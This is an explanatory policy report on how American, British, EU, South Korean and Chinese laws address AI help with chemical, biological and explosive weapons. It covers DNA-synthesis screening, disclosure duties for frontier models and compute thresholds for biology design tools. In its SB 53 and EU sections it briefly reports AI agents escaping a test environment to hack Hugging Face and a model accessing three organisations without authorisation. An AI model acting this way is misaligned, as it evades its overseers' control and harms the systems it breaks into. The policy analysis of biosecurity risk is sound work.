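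It also replaces a system in which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the screeners, while the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-compliance training provider. This is a clear improvement for federally funded laboratories. But private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening, because the government lacks authority to regulate most sales of synthetic DNA, as the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on earlier guidance. Bills in both chambers of Congress would grant that authority, but neither has passed.

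Screening is voluntary in Britain, and a supplier that ignores the government's guidance commits no offence by doing so. The science ministry (DSIT) sets out what the government expects of suppliers and customers in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, which compares Britain with the United States.

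The European Commission proposed a binding regulation, the Biotech Act, on 16 December 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen. According to Mehta and Hopkins, member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. They expect adoption in 2027, which looks optimistic because Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that the Council, where member governments negotiate, was only then starting to discuss the regulation.

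All these rules concern suppliers and their customers. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about the American policy, which does not necessarily place any duty on the people who build design tools, though someone else may carry out screening later.

### Teaching someone to make a weapon

None of the laws described so far is mainly about explanation, which is what a chatbot provides. The American law that comes closest is 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a criminal provision Congress passed in 1999. It covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. Weapons of mass destruction here include chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so the law, unusually, puts explosives and CBRN weapons under the same rule. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

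To convict, prosecutors must prove that the defendant either intended the information to help bring about a federal crime of violence or gave it to a particular person knowing that this person intended to use it for one. A chemistry teacher who explains why some compounds are unstable meets neither condition. In 2020 an American soldier pleaded guilty under this provision after giving bomb-making information online, including to an undercover FBI agent.

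This offence is difficult to apply to AI. A model cannot commit it because a model is not a legal "person". A company can, but a developer that sells a general-purpose model does not usually intend its customers to carry out bombings, and its usage rules and filters would be evidence against such an intention. It is more plausible to argue that the company knew about an attack. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a planned attack and the chatbot helps anyway. The user's statement is on the company's servers, but perhaps no employee has read it. Courts usually attribute knowledge to a company through the people who work for it, and it is unclear whether an automated process could count. The case would be much stronger if a filter had flagged the conversation and an employee had read it and let it continue.

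A court would also have to decide whether the company "distributes" an answer that its software composes on request, and whether the First Amendment protects that answer. The intent and knowledge requirements help keep the law compatible with free speech, so a prosecutor could not easily argue for relaxing them. In 1997 a federal appeals court let a civil case proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it meant to assist murderers, and no AI developer is likely to concede that. Section 230, the law that often shields websites from liability for what users post, does not block federal criminal charges. No reported decision appears to settle how 842(p) applies to a model's output.

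A developer's general awareness that someone might misuse its model would not satisfy the wording. Dangerous-capability test results, even alarming ones, therefore do not by themselves make a company guilty, but they could become relevant evidence if the company also knew about a particular user's plan.

British law is stricter as written. It is an offence to instruct someone in making explosives or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it is a defence to show that the purpose was wholly unconnected with terrorism. It is also an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A professional safety tester should have such an excuse but would be wise to document it.

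On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and died at the scene. Six days later, Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, asking it about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. The sheriff called it the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. The police did not say that the attack had depended on the answers.

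On 17 May a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber. In a criminal complaint against an alleged supplier, the FBI stated that records from an AI chat application showed the bomber researching explosives. The supplier died in custody before a trial, so no court tested the evidence. The official accounts establish that the attacker in the first case consulted AI and allege that the attacker in the second did, but they do not measure uplift. Neither case produced a ruling on a developer's liability.

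### The 2022 experiment under each law

A well-known experiment shows whether these laws work together. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues describe an experiment that an American drug-discovery company ran while preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on new science and weapons treaties. The team had its own model propose toxic molecules instead of medicines. In under six hours, the model produced about 40,000 that scored above the team's threshold. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, note that the output included both known and novel agents. The toxicity was only predicted, and the team made none of the molecules.

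The table applies the laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Trigger | Did it apply to the experiment? | What would have changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing a pathogen or toxic chemical | No. The team had only computer files | Making one of the molecules in a type or amount that no peaceful purpose justified |
| Holding chemicals at a high-risk site | No. The US programme has lapsed, and it applied to large holdings | Nothing, unless Congress revives the programme and the firm stores far more material |
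| Possessing explosives or their precursors | No. The work had nothing to do with explosives | Work with those materials |
| Sending technology abroad | Probably not, for a bare list of predicted molecules | Sharing production know-how for a listed chemical, or knowingly supplying a weapons programme |
| Taking federal research money | No, even if a grant had paid for it. The work was computational and the molecules were not biological agents | A plan to make a biological toxin or modify a pathogen |
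| Buying synthetic DNA | No. The molecules were not DNA or RNA | Ordering genetic material with a federal grant |
| Teaching someone to make a weapon | No. The team wanted to warn people | Passing on instructions with the intent or knowledge that 842(p) requires |

Export control is the only row where the answer is in real doubt. Two of the four authors worked in Europe, so the results could plausibly have been sent abroad. A molecular structure does not show how to make the substance, and a new molecule will seldom be on a control list by name. The team sensibly kept the dangerous results to itself. But if it had posted the whole file online, the exception for published information would probably have exempted the file from the Commerce Department's ordinary controls, so the most dangerous choice might have been the easiest to defend under those rules.

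There is also a gap after the experiment, when someone who wanted one of these molecules might order it from a contract chemistry firm. Such firms must observe the controls on listed chemicals, and many check their customers, but American law has no chemical equivalent of the new DNA-screening policy. Checking orders against a list would not identify a molecule that nobody had made before. The criminal ban would still apply to a customer who wanted it as a poison, but the authorities would have to find out about that purpose some other way.

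### Whether control of materials is enough

Some people would say that the law handled the 2022 experiment correctly. On this view, a list of molecules hurts nobody until someone makes one, so governments should regulate laboratories, chemical stores and DNA suppliers rather than software. Controls on materials work whether the advice came from a chatbot, a textbook or an accomplice, and they interfere less with research and speech than controls on software would.

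Considerable evidence supports this argument. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier, which fits the novices' poor results in Hong's laboratory study. Mehta and Hopkins report that researchers still regard DNA synthesis as the main point for intercepting misuse. In June 2026 scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in favour of mandatory screening. AI companies were among the supporters, according to the Congressional Research Service. The companies have an interest in a rule that puts the work on DNA suppliers, though that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

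The argument depends on controls that governments have not yet built. American screening rules do not cover private buyers, British ones are voluntary, and the chemical-site programme ended more than three years ago. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA-synthesis and export controls as the main safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but argues that the authorities lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

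AI can also weaken these controls. Many screening systems check for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that design tools can produce sequences that function similarly but look quite different. NIST has raised the same concern. Screeners can improve, and the November policy has NIST test them, but they need to know what the latest models can do, and much of that information is in the developers' test results. Better control of materials would probably prevent more harm per dollar than most rules on software, and it should come first. It would work better if the people running it could see those test results, but none of the laws in this section gives them the right to do so.

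In Case A, export controls may limit which staff can handle the test material, but none of these laws requires chemical weapons or explosives tests, or routine reporting of their results to an authority. In Case B, the university may build and release its genome model, even with a federal grant, provided no entity of concern is involved. In Case C, the firm can generate toxic molecules on its own computers without triggering any of these laws, but the criminal ban on chemical weapons applies if it physically makes one without a peaceful purpose.

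## AI laws and what they make developers disclose

For about a year, the US government had a right to see dangerous-capability test results. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report these results if they were building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. Commerce had 90 days to impose the requirement, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

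No federal requirement has replaced it. Several American states, the EU and South Korea now have laws on frontier models, but the state laws mainly require companies to publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they test for and how they respond to them. The EU gives a regulator the most access to the test results.

### The federal duty that ended

Under the 2023 order, companies had to report what they were training, who held the finished model's weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance on the testing. Until it did, companies had to include any results on whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

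The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because such models are much smaller than chatbots and might be dangerous at that size. Both figures were provisional, and Commerce could replace them.

The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He did not restore mandatory reporting in the 2026 order, number 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as expanding voluntary oversight without formal licensing or preclearance. The lower threshold for biology ended when the old order was revoked, and none of the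 state laws described below has restored it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law also covers only models with broad training data and a general purpose, which would exclude most specialised design tools whatever their size.

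Nearly every duty depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
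- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is a rough legal version of uplift, but it favors developers. A model might find, combine and explain scattered public facts far faster than a novice could, and the company could still argue that the facts were already public.

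A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

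A developer must give the state less information in confidence than it must publish. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

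California's AI safety law, SB 53, does not count an alarming test result as a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires harm that has already happened, and the part on loss of control requires death or bodily injury. This summer OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrow scope a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies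 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). The Act does not let any official order a test or delay a release. Companies above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

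Officials may learn more about weapons testing through the whistleblower rules than through the reporting rules. The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the specialists in the March adverts. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, the company may not stop them from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority. An official could learn of an unpublished chemical test this way, but only if an employee was worried enough to report it.

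### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

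A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, so New York could eventually require more detail than California does.

The earlier bill would have required companies to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General, and to pay for an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the audit requirement was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

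Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, largely follows the other two laws but also requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework, so the auditor has little to check on chemistry if the framework contains few commitments about it.

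The federal government has opposed these laws without removing them. Days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, the National Law Review reported. The order set up a Justice Department team to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot itself repeal a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, a think-tank study from October 2026, still treats all three laws as part of the rules that developers face. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, so a single federal act could end the duties it imposes.

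### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Act covers foreign companies that put a model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but only if it can generate language, images or video, which a genome model cannot.

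Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

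The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. By the time a model goes on the market, they must also send the office a Model Report covering the risk assessment, the test results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They can submit the full report slightly later if they send an interim version.

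The Code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions, and requires companies to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public gets only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must decide internally who oversees, owns, monitors and checks each risk. The regulator should therefore at least know whom to ask about a chemical test.

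The Model Report is the closest existing equivalent to what the 2023 American order required. It is better in some ways, because it includes the company's reasoning and goes to an office that can act on it.

The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not weaken these requirements. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

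### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It acts through the AI Office and can demand documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model. Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It normally holds a structured dialogue before issuing such an order, in which the developer can offer commitments.

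Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen notes that they also apply to incomplete or misleading answers and to refusals of access, so a company risks a fine if it leaves an awkward test out of its reply.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

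After the summer's security incidents, which included the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

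*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The incidents concern hacking, but they raise a legal question that matters just as much for weapons tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers dispute that it does, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Stanciuc reports the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

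If the narrow reading is right, a company could discover that an unreleased model gives dangerous help with chemistry and not have to tell the AI Office anything until it decides to sell the model. The Code partly avoids this problem because signatories assess risk throughout a model's development, but their main report is still due only at release.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet further criteria on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, run a system for handling incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. The ministry could therefore receive results from weapons-related tests, although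 the Act does not list CBRN weapons or specify which tests to run. Fines are low, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public, and its main rules have no compute threshold. Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The assessment focuses on content, including political content. The measures do not cover models that an organisation develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but it is guidance and does not require developers to report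 tests.

### The laws side by side

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, or designation | At least 10²⁶, plus further tests |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None | None |
| Weapons named | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN, in the Code | None |
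| What the company publishes | Framework, and summaries of assessments and results at release | The same | Summaries, where needed | No test results |
| What an authority receives in confidence | Summaries of risk from internal use | The same | Unredacted framework and Model Report; other documents on request | Results of risk-management work |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the Code | No fixed number of days |
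| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 30 million won |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |

### Explosives fall outside the definitions

If a frontier model gave a man expert help in building a large conventional bomb and he killed 60 people with it, the attack would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The death toll would pass the state's threshold, but the bomb isn't a CBRN weapon, and the model neither acted on its own nor escaped anyone's control. The definition would cover the same help with a dirty bomb. New York uses the same definition, so its law has the same gap.

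The gap is narrower in the EU. The Code names only CBRN weapons, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include threats to public security. A company could conclude that explosives belong on its list, or that one bomb doesn't meet the definition's requirement that the harm spread "at scale".

The number of victims can't justify leaving explosives out. A pathogen can kill far more people than a truck bomb, but the Californian law counts an incident with 51 deaths or serious injuries as a catastrophe when the weapon is chemical, and conventional bombs have often killed more people than that. Another argument for the omission is that instructions for making explosives have long been in circulation, so the uplift from a model may be smaller.

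### Publishing a framework is different from handing over results

Suppose the company in Case A finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The framework on its website already describes how it tests for such risks, but SB 53 does not require the company to tell the state what it found. Letting an outside evaluator try the model does not count as releasing it, so this does not trigger a report either. The quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services covers risks from the company's internal use, and a test of what a future customer might do with the model does not clearly belong there.

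If the company adds safeguards and releases the model, it must publish a summary of the assessment and its result. It can redact details on public-safety grounds, and a sensible company would. The company keeps the unredacted version, which the law does not require it to send to anyone. If the company shelves the model, it never has to publish a report. In Europe, a signatory of the Code would have to send the AI Office a full Model Report, but only if the model went on the market.

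The 2023 order differed in that it required developers to report the test results themselves, on an ongoing basis. California's law gives the public more information than the order did, but it gives the government much less.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of disclosure laws point out that governments know little about AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones leave people exposed. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence base for later regulation. AEI argues that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If a legislature had required specific chemistry tests in 2023, they would probably be obsolete today.

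These laws also hold companies to what they disclose. California can fine a company for breaking the promises in its published framework or for making materially misleading statements about them. Before 2026, a company could quietly drop a promised test without violating any AI-specific law in the state.

SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Legislators knew that the law was loose, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A company can write a vague framework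 and comply with it fully, and because it can be fined for breaking its commitments, it has a reason to commit to less.

The EU has the same problem in a milder form. An open letter summarised by Uuk says that the most demanding duties rest on what companies report about themselves, including compute use and evaluation results, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims. The AI Office has had the legal power to do so only since August. The EU can also impose much larger fines. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

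For most AI risks, the supporters of starting with disclosure have the stronger argument. Tests of whether a model could help make weapons are an exception. Disclosure works by letting outsiders check a company's claims, but these test results are too sensitive to publish in full. The redactions are justified, but they remove most of what outsiders would need to check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity. For these tests, a confidential channel to a competent authority is more useful than a longer public report. Among these laws, only the EU's clearly provides such a channel and gives the authority power to test the model.

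In Case A, California requires the company to publish a summary of the chemical results once it releases the model. The EU's AI Office should also receive a full report if the company has signed the Code and sells in the EU. None of these laws expressly requires tests on explosives. In Cases B and C, the genome model and the molecule generator almost certainly fall outside all of these laws because they are too small, too specialised or both.

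## Specialised biology and chemistry models that fall below the legal thresholds

Laws on frontier models mostly use training computation as a proxy for danger. This works reasonably well for chatbots, whose abilities have tended to grow with computation. Design tools for biology and chemistry are much smaller, and most fall far below the legal thresholds regardless of what they can do.

### How design tools differ from chatbots

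A chatbot learns mainly from text and replies in words, while a design tool learns from scientific data, such as genomes, protein structures or the measured properties of molecules, and returns a sequence, a shape or a score. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation on a survey of biological tools by the research organisation RAND, that safety frameworks built around content filters and refusals do not fit such tools. A filter screens for harmful requests, but a query to a protein model may be just a string of letters standing for amino acids, which does not show the user's purpose.

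Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier chatbot, but many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data. The RAND survey found tools from 76 countries. Most users of these tools are scientists, and academic groups often publish the whole model for anyone to download.

Experts disagree about how dangerous these tools are. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* suggests that chatbots mainly lower the skill an attacker needs, while some biological tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible. Other researchers think today's tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

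The distinction between the two kinds of model may not last, since general-purpose models can already operate some design tools. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says he expects AI agents will soon answer people's biological questions by using such tools. The frontier laws would then cover the agent but probably not the tools it runs.

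### The arithmetic for Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, and the chipmaker Nvidia. It learned from the DNA of organisms ranging from bacteria to humans, and it can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. It is a good test case because its developers published the figures needed to calculate its training computation. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the full version has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion training units, each a single letter of DNA.

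A common rule of thumb multiplies the two numbers together and then by six. For every unit of data, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. So:

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations

The paper's own table has the same figure. This estimate ignores some technical details, such as numerical precision, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four to change any row below.

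| Threshold | Operations | Where Evo 2 falls |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | About 44 times too small |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 4.4 times too small |
| EU guidelines, sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³, plus language, image or video output | About 22 times over, but with the wrong kind of output |
| US order of 2023, biological sequence models (revoked) | 10²³ | About 22 times over |

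California's threshold is further off than the ratio suggests. To reach it, a developer who kept Evo 2's balance between size and data would need about 6.7 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as much DNA. Evo 2's curated training collection holds 8.8 trillion letters, so the larger model would have to train on all of it about seven times. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from Meta, took 3.64 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is 16 times as many as Evo 2 and enough to exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

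The revoked American threshold would have covered the full Evo 2, but such a line can be arbitrary, because whether it covers the smaller version depends on which parameter count is used. The developers describe this version as having 7 billion parameters, which, with 2.4 trillion training units, puts it just over 10²³ operations. The technical specifications give 6.5 billion, which puts it just under. The lower threshold also applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains, so it never covered molecule generators.

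The more basic problem is that nobody has shown that the amount of computation used to train a model in this field predicts how dangerous it is, which GovAI calls an open question. A small model trained on the right measurements of a dangerous virus might be more worrying than a very large one trained on plant genomes.

### Whether a genome model is "general-purpose"

Evo 2 might fall outside the EU's duties even if it were five times larger, because the AI Act applies them to general-purpose models. Such models must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Evo 2 can score mutations in bacteria, plants and people, help to locate genes, and write new DNA. A lawyer could argue that these are a wide range of tasks, or that they are all part of the single task of modelling DNA.

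The Act does not settle whether a model that is general within only one science counts as general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) checked the Act's text against ESM3, a family of protein models. One passage in the preamble favours including such models, because it treats a model with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training as general. Another gives text, audio, images and video as its examples, which weighs against including them.

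The Commission's guidelines weigh against covering biology models. One criterion is whether a model can generate language, because the Commission believes language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason in a way that no other kind of output does. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as out of scope. Evo 2's developers call it a language model, but its language is DNA, and the guidelines appear to mean human language.

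Guidelines are not law, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and the Act's criteria mention biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated, or using other EU legislation, such as export controls and the proposed Biotech Act.

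Designation would probably be the fastest of these, but the Commission would first have to treat a protein model as general-purpose, which conflicts with how its own guidelines interpret the term. The developer might also invoke the Act's exclusion for models used exclusively for scientific research. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note that this exclusion limits EU oversight. However, a model that anyone can download for any purpose probably does not qualify for it.

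The ESM3 study wrongly attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, which is open to download. In Brixi and colleagues' table, that figure belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and stays on the company's servers. The open version has 1.4 billion parameters, and the rule of thumb puts it well below 10²³ operations. It would therefore fail the guidelines' computation test as well as the language test, even though it cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded it.

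### What the surveys found

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Webster and colleagues produced in 2025 for RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is the best evidence on how many small models are worrying. They collected 1,131 tools: 890 from the scientific literature, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from targeted searches. Of these, 367 seemed to have potentially leading capabilities. The team then chose 57 tools from eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and scored each in detail on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability.

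RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action. Bengio and colleagues' percentages for high-risk and open-source tools come from these results, and the underlying numbers are small. Their 61.5%, for example, is eight of the 13 Red tools. The research team also picked the 57 to cover a variety of leading tools, so the results don't show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. They do show that some of the most worrying ones are free to download. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so any such list dates quickly, and RAND is now building a continuously updated observatory to replace it.

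Bengio and colleagues cite another survey, which found safeguards of some form in only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11. Many of the rest may not need any. It would be more useful to know how many of the dangerous tools have safeguards, which the overall percentage does not show.

Some developers restrict access to their models. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers, and the company behind ESM3 offers its two larger versions only through an online service with safety filtering. No law required either company to do this.

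### Leaving dangerous data out

The main voluntary safeguard for open models is to leave hazardous data out of their training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, the model predicted the genomes of such viruses poorly, its scores were unrelated to how well human viruses' proteins functioned, and the sequences it generated for such proteins were effectively random. But the developers warned that later training for a specific task might undo this precaution. ESM3's developers likewise removed a large set of viral proteins from the open version's training data.

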